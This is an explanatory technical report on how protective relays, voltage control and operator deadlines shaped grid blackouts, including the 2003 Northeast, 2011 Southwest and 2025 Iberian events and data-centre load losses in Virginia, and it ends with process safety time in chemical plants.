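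The cascade took about seven minutes. Until about 16:09, the grid was still settling after each loss. Most of the cascade happened in the last two and a half minutes, when thousands of events occurred, far too fast for anyone to follow. More than 508 generating units shut down, and tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada lost power.

The task force found that every one of these relays worked according to its settings. It concluded that they did not cause the blackout but greatly sped it up and spread it. It estimated that without those trips, the overloaded lines might have held for up to 20 or 30 minutes each, and the period of stable but worsening conditions might have lasted between 15 minutes and an hour. Operators could have used that time to cut off some customers in Ohio and keep power on for the rest.

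It is less certain that they would have done so. FirstEnergy's operators had already had an hour to respond. Their alarm system had failed, and judging by the logs, one operator knew this at 14:14 and another only at 15:45, though somebody may have written the entries later. The company's vice president for system operations told investigators that the operators had the tools to calculate the effects of the next line failure but apparently had not used them. Extra time would have helped only if somebody, perhaps in a neighbouring control room, had recognised the problem. Automatic load shedding might have been more dependable. The task force's modelling indicates that a scheme to shed load when voltage falls, which northeast Ohio lacked, might have acted by 16:09:06 and removed enough demand to relieve the lines.

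Fast trips also kept the blackout from spreading further. Relays cut the northeast off from the rest of the eastern grid, and the areas to the south and west were mostly unaffected. A rule that slowed relays in general would have risked a wider blackout.

### The margin that PRC-023 requires

North America responded with a standard for relays that trip on load. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) approved the first version, PRC-023, on 18 March 2010, more than six years after the blackout. The standard requires relays to detect all faults without limiting how much power a line can carry or "interfer[ing] with system operators' ability to protect system reliability".

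The standard's first criterion is that a line relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for a loading of about four hours. Engineers have to check this with the voltage at 85% of normal and a large share of reactive power, conditions like those on the Sammis-Star line. If the owner has calculated how much the line can carry for 15 minutes, a 15% margin above that figure is enough. Both margins are based on ratings for how long a line can carry a given load, which is the time an operator has to reduce it.

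In the earlier example, the relay would have to tolerate 2,250 amperes at 85% voltage, which it measures as 75 ohms, so its zone 3 could no longer extend to 100 ohms. The overload of 1,900 amperes, which the relay measures as 94 ohms, would then no longer trip the line, and the operator would decide what to do. But the relay would also no longer detect faults between 75 and 100 ohms away, so something else would have to provide backup for them. Even before the blackout, many regions had gone further and stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kV and above.

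The usefulness of a margin above a rating depends on how accurate the rating is. FirstEnergy gave the Sammis-Star line an emergency rating of 1,310 MVA, a measure of the total power it may carry, while its neighbours and the regional coordinators used 1,076 MVA. A relay setting of 150% of the rating would be 1,965 MVA on FirstEnergy's figure and 1,614 MVA on the others'. The owner's figure is the one that applies. With the higher rating, the relay would trip later, but FirstEnergy's operators would also become concerned later. The standard did not end the problem, since relays on overloaded transformers tripped before operators could respond in the September 2011 blackout in the southwestern United States.

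### Data centres that disconnect themselves

PRC-023 applies to transmission line owners, generator owners, and distribution companies. It does not cover the protection that customers install on their own premises, which now controls thousands of megawatts in northern Virginia.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent fault. Most faults are temporary, so grid companies program breakers to close again automatically in case the fault has gone. The breakers at each end of this line were set to try three times, and most of the attempts were staggered, so the fault came back five times. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the relays worked correctly each time and cleared the fault in 42 to 66 milliseconds. During each fault, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

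Data centres responded by moving about 1,500 MW of demand to their own backup supplies. Grid companies' equipment did not disconnect any of it. A data centre has batteries or flywheels that take over instantly when the voltage dips. Many battery systems return to the grid automatically as soon as the voltage recovers, but flywheel systems backed by diesel engines usually need someone to switch them back by hand.

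Most of the loss came from another scheme, which counts dips. A typical version moves the data centre to backup power if it detects three dips within a minute and leaves it there until staff reconnect it. In the NERC presentation *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, Bauer (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. On 10 July the dips came 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds after the start. About 1,260 MW of load left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

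The relays and the counters each worked as designed, but nobody had coordinated their timing, as engineers do for relays on neighbouring lines. If the breakers had waited more than a minute between attempts to reclose, a counter of this kind would never have reached three. NERC advises grid companies to consider such losses when they set their reclosing times. However, longer waits would prolong outages for customers on ordinary lines after temporary faults.

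The 2024 event did little harm. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage peaked 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. They had time to do this because a surplus of this size moves the grid toward its limits slowly. Operators would have less control over when the disconnected demand returns, and NERC warns that a large block reconnecting at once could cause further problems.

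### Larger losses and the rules since

The losses have since grown. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and other states, reports a similar loss of 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. That morning, a mechanical failure caused a fault on a 230 kV line. Relays cleared it normally, but data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected. The voltage rose because the lines were suddenly carrying less power, and the high voltage made more data centres disconnect, much as it tripped one generator after another in Spain in April 2025.

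PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, more than the 3,000 MW loss of generation for which continental Europe sized its primary reserve. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the area control error back within its limit in nine minutes, while NERC allows 30. The chair of PJM's operating committee said that the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Their owners have reason to be cautious, since computers and cooling equipment are vulnerable to voltage dips and the owners don't bear the cost of a disturbance on the grid. PJM had the same problem with wind and solar farms, and in 2019 it approved voluntary guidelines for them to stay connected during minor disturbances (known as "ride through").

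NERC's first response to the 2024 event, a review published in January 2025, was also advisory. It recommended that grid companies study how much load a fault could remove, obtain models of large customers' equipment and agree how fast those customers may reconnect. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert on data centres and similar loads. The grid companies that deal with them had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, according to *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. NERC's standards still did not cover the data centres themselves.

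FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued six days before the July event, gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to file the first mandatory standards and the rules for registering such customers. NERC must also file a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October. According to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026), they would apply to computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November.

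The first standards will not specify how deep or how long a voltage dip a data centre must ride through. PJM expects NERC to set those limits in 2027, and NERC (2026) lists them as a high priority. Regional operators are moving sooner. PJM's November filing included ride-through provisions for large computing loads. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* quotes PJM as intending them to guard against a repeat of the 22 July event. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT is already putting mandatory ride-through requirements into effect, according to Casey Bell's *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (2026).

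## Manual voltage control and the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

When the Virginia data centres disconnected in July 2026, PJM's operators had minutes to deal with the surplus power. On 28 April 2025, a rise in voltage blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in less than 90 seconds, cutting power to more than 50 million people. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but its staff switched it by hand.

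### Why lightly loaded lines raise the voltage

In an alternating current grid, some power flows back and forth many times a second without doing useful work. This reactive power, measured in MVAr, the counterpart of megawatts, builds up the magnetic fields around coils and the electric fields between wires, and returns when the fields collapse. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and electric fields supply it. Voltage rises where supply exceeds absorption and falls where supply is too low. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so a surplus has to be absorbed close to where it arises.

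A transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. The electric field between the wires and the ground supplies an amount that depends on the voltage and hardly changes with load. The line absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. A typical 200 km line at 400 kV supplies about 128 MVAr. When it carries 1,000 MW, it absorbs 375 MVAr, so on balance it lowers the voltage. At 600 MW the two amounts nearly cancel. At 300 MW it absorbs only 34 MVAr and adds the other 94 MVAr to the grid.

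Connecting another line therefore raises the voltage, because the new line supplies reactive power and takes load off neighbouring lines. Cutting exports to another country also reduces the load on the lines.

### The devices that lower it

Abdallah Albustami and Ahmad Taha, two engineers at Vanderbilt University, give typical response times for the main devices in *The Iberian Blackout*.

| Device | Response time | In Spain in April 2025 |
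|---|---|---|
| Conventional generator with an automatic voltage regulator | A few hundred milliseconds | Few large units running |
| Solar or wind inverter that controls voltage | Tens to a few hundred milliseconds | Rules kept these plants in another mode |
| STATCOM, a bank of power electronics that supplies or absorbs reactive power | Within 100 milliseconds | Few in the grid |
| Shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power while connected | Depends on who or what switches it | Operators switched them by hand |

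Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 MVAr for every 100 MW it generates. If it cuts its output, it absorbs less and the voltage rises, even if the voltage is already too high.

A procedure dating from 2000 required large conventional generators to adjust their reactive power in response to voltage. Each unit calculated its own reactive power target, and Red Eléctrica checked the results only afterwards. A unit passed if at least 9 of 12 samples in an hour met the requirement. The procedure set no explicit time limit for a unit to respond.

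### From two oscillations to a blackout

A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E and published the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* in March 2026. The times and losses below come from that report, a briefing on it, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Generation tripped so far |
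|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate 0.63 times a second, driven by a converter in southern Spain | |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Large areas of the European grid swing against each other every five seconds | |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and small ones by 208 MW | |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip (727 MW) | 1,082 MW |
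| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in several provinces (928 MW) | 2,010 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating current lines to France open | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct current link to France trips | |

Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines within Spain, reducing exports and changing how the direct current link worked. These measures also raised the voltage, for the reasons given in the line example, but at 12:32 it was still below 420 kV, the upper limit in most of Europe.

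Then the renewable plants cut their output. At a power factor of 0.98, a 500 MW reduction removes about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption over 48 seconds. When the Granada transformer tripped, 165 MVAr of absorption disappeared at once.

The Granada relay tripped although the 400 kV grid was at only 417.9 kV. It measured the voltage on the transformer's 220 kV side, which a fixed transformer setting made higher relative to its nominal value. The relay tripped without delay. Control room staff watching the 400 kV grid would have seen a voltage inside the normal European range.

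Each trip raised the voltage at the remaining plants, which tripped more relays. Other sources also had to replace the lost power, and the strain on the connections to France grew until the two grids could no longer stay synchronized.

### Why the control room could not stop it

The operators had 79 seconds between the first rise in voltage and the loss of synchronism, and only the last 22 came after the Granada trip. Some of the reactors they needed were disconnected because voltages had been low during the oscillations a few minutes earlier. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, and according to ENTSO-E the rest could not be connected in time because manual switching takes processing time. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only generators, STATCOMs and direct current links in the right mode could have limited the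 voltage.

Connecting every reactor beforehand would have carried its own risk. According to a Red Eléctrica report, voltages around 11:00 fell about 10 kV below 400 kV, then rose about 30 kV in some substations between 11:04 and 11:09. An operator who connects reactors to lower a high voltage may have to disconnect them minutes later. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mostly of reactors and lines. It warns that so many actions can make it hard for operators to keep track of the grid. Rapid switching can also outpace the automatic security analysis, which control rooms typically run every five or ten minutes.

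The operators had ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the final rise, and the reactors they connected helped steady the voltage until 12:32. But they had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what the generators delivered, according to pv magazine's report on the panel's findings. They also could not see most of the voltages that the relays were measuring.

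Three weeks later, North Macedonia had a blackout that developed slowly enough for people to act. On the night of 18 May 2025, high voltage on lightly loaded lines tripped two transformers at 02:26, according to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026). Operators had both back in service by 02:52, but both had tripped again by 03:34, and the blackout came at 04:59. A security analysis before the incident had predicted excessive voltage at every 400 kV substation. Having time to respond was not enough, because reconnecting the transformers did not remove the surplus reactive power that had caused the high voltage. During the restoration, operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting two lines to neighbouring countries.

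### Why load shedding did not help

Load shedding worked as designed in both countries, but it came too late because the frequency fell below its thresholds only after the relays had disconnected much of the generation. It was also meant to correct frequency, when the problem was voltage. Disconnecting demand during an overvoltage cascade raises the voltage further, because the lines are more lightly loaded and customers' motors no longer absorb reactive power.

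Albustami and Taha simulated a similar collapse in which load shedding removed 6.6 GW of load in half a second. The voltage at the remaining renewable plants rose to 131% of normal, and all of them tripped.

Much more inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. Spain and Portugal still lost synchronism in the panel's simulations, which UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes. The panel recommended that defence plans also respond to fast changes in voltage.

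### Counting only the controls that act in time

Albustami and Taha propose a method that operators could use to predict such a cascade. For each relay, it takes the margin between the relay's setting and the voltage the relay measures, which may differ from the voltage on the main grid. It then calculates how far a possible event, such as the loss of a plant, would raise that voltage within the relay's time window, typically a second or two. If the rise is at least as large as the margin, the method predicts that the relay will respond. It adds the effect of any plants that trip and repeats the calculation until no further relay reaches its setting. The calculation always ends because plants that trip are never reconnected during it.

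Suppose all relays trip at 110% of normal voltage, and plant B's relay measures 109% while plant C's measures 109.5%. Losing plant A raises both voltages by 0.6 percentage points, to 109.6% at B and 110.1% at C, so C trips. Losing C raises B's voltage by another 0.5 points, to 110.1%, and B trips too. A check of only the direct effect of A's loss on B would have found B safe.

Only the voltage reduction that a control achieves within the window counts. If a STATCOM lowered C's voltage by 0.2 points within that window, the rise would use 80% of C's margin and the cascade would stop at A. A large reactor that takes 30 seconds to switch on would not help.

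They tested the method on 185 events in four standard grid models, including one of Britain, which they changed to give high voltages and many plants at a fixed power factor. In a detailed simulation, 55 of the events tripped further plants within a second. The method flagged all 55, along with five harmless ones, and no plant that it classified as safe tripped. It was less accurate at predicting how far a cascade would spread, and usually overestimated the number of trips.

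The study also searched for the smallest fast action that would prevent each cascade. In the worst event on a model of the northeastern United States, having the renewable plants absorb an extra 73 MVAr prevented all four trips, while 400 MVAr of manually switched reactors prevented none. The reactors' failure follows from the 30-second delay the study assumed for them.

The method predicted that 60 events would reach a relay's setting, and no remedy was fast enough for 26 of them. In one, the disconnection of a large load raised a plant's voltage above the relay's setting within 5 milliseconds, but the fastest device started to respond only after 20. Only action beforehand would help in these cases, such as postponing a switching operation, slowing a change in output or connecting a reactor, and operators have time for that. The calculation took 76 to 220 seconds on a grid model with 2,000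 nodes, so it could inform such decisions but was too slow to have guided anyone during the final minute in Spain.

They used the same large model to imitate the Iberian collapse. The first version did not collapse in any of 57 simulations, and they then changed ten features to resemble Spain, including a large surplus of reactive power and a weak connection to the neighbouring grid. A drop of 708 MW in renewable output then set off a cascade, and the area separated 4.1 seconds after the first trip. When they let the renewable plants control voltage, none tripped. The simulation supports the panel's account of the mechanism. However, they chose its conditions with the outcome in mind, and its voltages rose more slowly than those in Spain.

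The method needs data that grid operators often lack. Given only voltages measured on the main grid, it could not assess 98% of the plants. It has so far been tested only against simulations, not against measurements from a real grid.

### The dispute over the reactors

In its own report, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its reactors had worked correctly. It argued that, as static devices, they are "unsuitable instruments" for replacing the dynamic control that certain generators had to provide. It denies any breach, and when the panel reported, it said that "Red Eléctrica did not fail" (Enlit, *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, 2026).

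EPRI puts more weight on the grid itself, which it says had a long-standing problem with high voltage, few dynamic devices of its own, and little automatic switching of reactors. It adds that fewer large generators able to control voltage were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025, and that nobody replaced one that had become unavailable the night before. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for the review, so EPRI's funders have as much at stake as Red Eléctrica.

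The panel had no mandate to assign liability, but it found that several conventional generators matched their reactive power target in less than 75% of the samples that morning. It did not decide whether they had broken the rules. It also listed the manual operation of reactors among the root causes.

Red Eléctrica's argument is strongest for the last few seconds, because in tests by Albustami and Taha even reactors that switched automatically after 150 milliseconds could not stop the worst cascades on their own. The argument is weaker for the 57 seconds before the Granada trip, when automatic reactors would have had time to connect. It is unclear how many would have been enough, because the voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute and the panel's static models reproduce only 3 to 4 kV of that.

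### The panel's other causes

The panel found several causes and treated ineffective voltage control as the central problem. Its simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The other causes explain why the rise in voltage did so much damage.

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, and power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left a margin of 0 or 5 kV. With the usual European limit of 420 kV, the margin is about 20 kV, according to CGCOII (2025), a Spanish engineers' body. Some plants also tripped below the voltages they were supposed to withstand, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

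The role of rooftop solar is less certain. Data from two inverter manufacturers show that many small systems disconnected as the voltage rose, but grid operators cannot monitor most of these systems, and the panel could not investigate them in depth.

Its recommendations are voluntary and include having generators control voltage wherever possible and applying the 420 kV limit in Spain. Power Magazine summarises the advice on reactors as replacing manual activation with automatic control. Enlit gives a more cautious account, in which grid operators should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate.

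### What Spain has changed

Spain's regulator approved new rules for voltage control on 12 June 2025, less than two months after the blackout, to suit a grid with more power electronics. The official gazette, BOE (2026), published a further version on 10 July 2026. In October 2025, Red Eléctrica authorised the first renewable plants to provide dynamic voltage control, starting on 1 January 2026. A plant must show that it can follow a voltage target in real time, and in return it gets priority when the operator decides which plants may run.

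New equipment takes longer. In July 2025 the environment ministry, MITECO (2025), approved the first changes to the national grid plan devoted solely to operating and controlling the grid. These changes included new reactors. A larger amendment followed in 2026. MITECO lists 51 projects, including four STATCOMs, 20 new reactors and eight magnetically controlled reactors, which can adjust the voltage more precisely. The ministry wants this equipment to replace the gas-fired power stations that now run mainly to control voltage and damp oscillations.

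Red Eléctrica is also preparing regional markets for reactive power, which it planned to introduce from the fourth quarter of 2026, according to pv magazine. They will probably start in the south, centre and east of the country. Red Eléctrica says that Spain has already carried out, or is carrying out, many of the panel's recommendations.

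## Time limits for operators in grid reliability standards

Because grid companies can't prevent equipment from failing, they try to run the grid so that no single failure does wider harm. Engineers call this rule the N-1 criterion, where N stands for all the lines, transformers and generators in service. North American standards require the grid to remain stable, without cascading outages, after the unexpected loss of any one of these elements. If protection has to disconnect several elements to isolate one fault, FERC counts them as a single loss.

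A grid that has survived one loss may not survive another, so the operator has to rearrange the flows until the remaining grid meets the criterion again. Reliability standards limit how long this may take.

### Securing the grid after a loss

Suppose three parallel lines carry 2,100 MW into a city. Each can carry 1,000 MW indefinitely and 1,200 MW for 30 minutes. If one line trips, the other two carry 1,050 MW each. This is more than they can carry indefinitely, but the operator has 30 minutes to reduce the flow.

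If a second line tripped during that half hour, the last one would have to carry 2,100 MW, and protection would disconnect it. The operator therefore has to cut the total flow to 1,200 MW, the most that one line could carry for a further 30 minutes. To do this, she needs 900 MW more generation in the city and 900 MW less outside it. If the city has only 500 MW of power stations that can start in time, she has to disconnect customers to make up the remaining 400 MW.

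### The deadlines

NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States when FERC approves them. In Europe, the main limits are in a 2017 EU regulation, the guideline on electricity transmission system operation.

| Task | Deadline | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Bring a flow back within an interconnection reliability operating limit | The limit's own time, at most 30 minutes | North America |
| Assess whether the grid would survive the next loss | At least every 30 minutes | North America |
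| Recover the area control error after a large loss of generation | 15 minutes | North America |
| Replace the reserves used in that recovery | A further 90 minutes | North America |
| Restore frequency after a large loss of generation | 15 minutes | Europe |
| Meet the N-1 criterion again after a loss | As soon as possible | Europe |

Exceeding an interconnection reliability operating limit could expose a wide area to instability or cascading outages. Each limit has a maximum time, Tv, for operators to bring the grid back within it, and NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) forbids a grid company to exceed the limit continuously for longer than Tv.

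The same standard requires the 30-minute assessment. Tv runs from the moment the flow exceeds the limit, even if nobody has noticed. If the excess begins just after one assessment and the operator learns of it only from the next, a Tv of 30 minutes has run out. Operators also have to monitor live flows, which should usually reveal the problem sooner, and control rooms typically run the analysis far more often than the standard requires. Operators must still assess the grid when the software fails, and NERC guidance covers how to do so without the contingency analysis program or even the whole energy management system.

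NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*, BAL-002-3, requires a balancing area to return its control error to zero within 15 minutes of a large loss of generation, or to its value before the loss if that was negative. Areas must hold reserves at least as large as the most severe single loss they could face. The deadline does not apply if several losses together exceed that size.

Continental Europe has a similar rule for a loss of generation. The area where the generator failed has to replace the missing power within 15 minutes. Manual reserves must deliver in full within 12.5 minutes of being ordered, so an operator who relies on them has about 2.5 minutes to notice the loss and order them. For overloaded lines, the EU regulation sets no fixed time limit. It exempts a grid company from the N-1 criterion for as long as the company needs to prepare and carry out a remedy.

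### Where the numbers came from

Some of the deadlines match what the equipment can withstand. In 2011, the Hassayampa–North Gila line in Arizona, part of a corridor that carries power to San Diego, had an operating limit of 1,800 MW and an emergency rating of 2,431 MW for 30 minutes. Wires and transformers heat up slowly, so engineers can calculate a time-limited rating like this one. Instability develops faster, and western U.S. rules at the time gave operators 20 minutes to deal with a stability problem and 30 for a thermal one.

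Start-up times also matter, because a deadline shorter than the time needed to start a power station would force operators to disconnect customers. The fastest gas turbines in southern California took about 10 minutes to start and reach full output, and others took 20.

The 15-minute recovery period is based more on custom than on technical analysis. According to NERC's *BAL-002-2 Background Document* (2015), the rule before 1996 gave areas one minute to start reducing the error and 10 minutes to bring it back to zero. The 1996 revision replaced both limits with a single 15-minute limit. The engineers who drafted the 2015 version called this limit a legacy requirement without a sound technical basis. They noted that an area generating too little before a failure could comply by returning to the same shortfall, and that its error could grow again after 15 minutes. They preferred a newer rule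 that tightens an area's limit as the frequency moves further from normal and allows 30 minutes to get back within it.

The 90-minute limit for replacing reserves also appears to be a matter of judgement. An earlier version of the standard, NERC's *Disturbance Control Performance*, called it a default that could be changed after analysis.

FERC has been stricter than the drafters about exceptions to the 15-minute limit. It approved their version in January 2017 but directed NERC to address its concerns about extensions of the period. Under the version approved in 2018, an area that has run short of reserves in an emergency may miss the deadline only if it has notified its reliability coordinator, the body that oversees several grid companies, and given a target time for recovery.

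### The chance of a second failure

The case for a deadline rests on how likely a second failure is while the grid is exposed. Suppose that after a first loss there are 20 elements whose failure would be dangerous, and that each fails unexpectedly twice a year. Together they fail 40 times in 8,760 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one within t hours is:

1 − e^(−40t / 8,760)

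The chance of a second failure within half an hour is 0.23%, or about one in 440. If ten losses a year leave the grid exposed for that long, a second failure will happen before the operators are prepared for it about once in 44 years.

| Time taken to secure the grid | Chance of a second failure | Expected interval, with ten exposures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.08% | 130 years |
| 30 minutes | 0.23% | 44 years |
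| 4 hours | 1.8% | 5.5 years |

These failure rates are only illustrative, but the pattern holds for any low rate. The risk grows in proportion to the time and doesn't jump at 30 minutes or any other point. The calculation can therefore show how much risk a longer deadline adds, but somebody still has to weigh that against the cost of starting power stations or disconnecting customers.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If a storm multiplies the failure rate by 50, the chance of a second failure within half an hour rises to 11%. A first failure can also cause a second, as happened in Britain after a lightning strike in August 2019. NERC counted 90 losses of generation between 2006 and 2011 that exceeded the affected area's most severe single loss, with up to 24 in one year. The drafters considered this very infrequent and pointed out that for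 a small area even a modest loss can exceed the threshold. They left such events out of the 15-minute rule because they considered a fixed recovery time too simple for these cases. They also warned that calling on all the reserves could sometimes overload lines.

### The blackout of 8 September 2011

In the US Southwest, the loss of one power line led to a blackout in 11 minutes. The Hassayampa–North Gila line tripped at 15:27:39 while carrying 1,391 MW toward San Diego. It had tripped before without wider consequences, most recently two months earlier. The FERC and NERC inquiry (2012) found that the grid did not meet the N-1 criterion on this hot afternoon, although both main routes into the area were well below their official limits.

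Most of the power moved to the other main route, a group of five lines running south from the Los Angeles area. An automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant was set to disconnect these lines if their total current stayed above 8,000 amperes.

| Time | Event | Current on the five lines afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | Hassayampa–North Gila line trips | 5,900 A |
| 15:28:16 | Two transformers at Coachella Valley trip within a second | 6,600 A |
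| 15:32:10 | Ramon transformer trips and local voltage collapses | About 7,200 A |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:42 | More transformers and a power station trip near the Arizona border | 7,800 A |
| 15:37:55 | A line west of Yuma trips | 8,400 A |
| 15:37:58 | An automatic scheme trips generators in Mexico (432 MW) | 9,500 A |
| 15:38:02 | The same scheme opens a line out of the San Diego area | 8,700 A |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme cuts off San Diego | |
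| 15:38:38 | The last of the isolated areas blacks out | |

The Imperial Irrigation District, a utility whose smaller lines run between the two main routes, owned the Coachella Valley transformers. Its engineers had set the relays cautiously, to trip at 127% of the transformers' normal rating, because the transformers were rare and expensive. The emergency rating was 110%, so operators had little room between an acceptable overload and a trip. Losing the big line pushed the load to 130%, and both transformers tripped within 40 seconds. A setting of 150%, in line with PRC-023, would not have tripped them at that load, but the standard did not apply because their low-voltage side was below 100 kV.

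The utility knew that losing both transformers would overload the one at Ramon. It planned to start gas turbines after the loss, which takes about 10 minutes, but that transformer lasted only four. It lasted that long because somebody had mistakenly set its relay to 207% of the normal rating instead of the intended 120%. After the blackout the utility corrected the setting, which in the inquiry's view made a similar cascade more likely.

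Operators elsewhere believed they had more time. Arizona Public Service, which ran the line that tripped first, told its neighbours and the reliability coordinator that the line would be back within minutes. But the voltages at its two ends were about 72 degrees out of phase, and a relay blocked the breaker from closing above 60 degrees. Narrowing the difference would have required shifting about 1,800 MW of generation between California and Arizona. The company had no tool to show its operators the angle, and the reliability coordinator waited for the line to return.

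The California grid operator, CAISO, wanted to reduce the flow on the five lines to below their combined limit of 2,500 MW and assumed it had 30 minutes. At 15:35 and 15:36 it called on power stations that needed 10 or 20 minutes to start. Nobody was watching the 8,000-ampere trigger, which was equivalent to about 3,100 MW.

San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected customers using 240 MW in about two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to. By the scheme's figures, that would have reduced the current on the five lines by about 600 amperes. The current would then have stayed below 8,000 amperes until the generators in Mexico tripped, and would have ended up at roughly 8,100. Disconnecting 240 MW might therefore have narrowly failed, but disconnecting slightly more might have worked.

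After San Diego was cut off, every stage of load shedding operated, but some generators tripped before it finished. Frequency fell below 57 Hz, where most of the remaining generators disconnected, and about 2.7 million customers across the region lost power.

### Threats faster than the deadline

The 2011 blackout exposed a weakness in fixed deadlines. A 30-minute limit suits a grid that stays stable after the first failure while operators prepare for an unrelated second one. In the blackout, the first failure caused the next within 40 seconds. FERC and NERC concluded that the flow on the Hassayampa–North Gila line should have had an interconnection reliability operating limit with a Tv of "essentially 0 minutes". The reliability coordinator for the West had not recognised any such limits, and grid companies there believed they did not need them as long as they operated within conditions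 they had studied.

Defenders of the deadlines can reply that 30 minutes was always a maximum. If Tv is close to zero, operators have to stay below the limit before anything fails, and they have hours to arrange this. The inquiry calculated that generating 600 MW more near San Diego and 600 MW less in Arizona would have kept the load on the Coachella Valley transformers to about 111% after the line tripped, well below the relay setting. Automatic schemes should handle anything that develops too fast for a person and can't be avoided in this way.

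The automatic schemes themselves are the weak point in this reply. The scheme that tripped the generators in Mexico existed to protect a transformer that was then at 38% of its normal rating. In the inquiry's simulation, if the scheme had opened only the line, the current would have settled at about 7,730 amperes and San Diego would probably have kept its power. Nobody had studied how the San Onofre scheme would affect the wider grid, because its owner had classed it as a safety net for extreme events and thought it needed no study. The inquiry found that if the scheme had operated by mistake on an otherwise normal day, it could have blacked out San Diego whenever demand there exceeded 3,500 MW. Demand was above that level for 851 hours in 2010.

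Assigning fast threats to automatic schemes therefore works only if engineers coordinate the schemes and operators know where each one will act. FERC and NERC recommended that operating limits take relay settings and such schemes into account. NERC now requires grid companies to monitor the status of these schemes, including relevant ones in neighbouring areas. Operators also need to know how close the flow is to triggering a scheme, because the scheme may act long before the deadline in the standard.

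## Process safety time and credit for operator response in industrial plants

Grid standards give operators the same deadline for many kinds of failure. Refineries and chemical works have no such common deadline, because one hazard may develop in seconds and another over several hours. Process engineers estimate how long each hazard would take to develop, then decide whether a person can be one of the defences against it.

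### The layers of a plant

*Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) describes the usual order of the protection layers. Basic control keeps temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. If it fails, an alarm tells an operator to act. If the operator doesn't act in time, a safety instrumented function trips part of the plant. This function consists of a sensor, a logic solver (usually a small dedicated computer) and a valve or switch, and has one specified task, such as closing a particular valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 100 bar. A relief device, such as a valve held shut by a spring until the pressure forces it open, needs neither a sensor nor electricity.

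Engineers don't use every layer of protection against every hazard. IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented functions in process plants. Under its guidance, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted as *Functional Safety* (2008), relief valves built to industry codes may be enough on their own. An automatic trip is then necessary only if the relief valve is too small or must not release the contents into the air.

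### Fitting the trip into the time available

The process safety time is the time between a dangerous failure and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did not act. For example, when the pump that cools a chemical reactor fails, the temperature rises until the reaction runs away and bursts the vessel, unless a valve opens to release a chemical that stops the reaction.

| Time after the pump fails | Event |
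|---|---|
| 2 min | Coolant stops flowing and the reactor starts to warm |
| 6 min | Temperature reaches the alarm setting |
| 20 min | Temperature reaches the trip point |
| 20 min 20 s | The sensor, inside a protective metal sleeve, warms to the trip point |
| 20 min 21 s | The sensor has sent its reading |
| 20 min 22 s | The logic solver orders the valve to open |
| 20 min 30 s | The valve is fully open |
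| 20 min 55 s | The chemical has mixed in and the temperature stops rising |
| 22 min | Without the trip, the vessel bursts |

The times for the sensor, logic solver and valve are standard allowances from Kenexis, an American safety consultancy. The valve gets 8 of the 10 seconds because valves move only about an inch per second. The other times are illustrative. The slowest steps in this trip are the warming of the sleeve and the mixing of the chemical, which faster electronics would not shorten.

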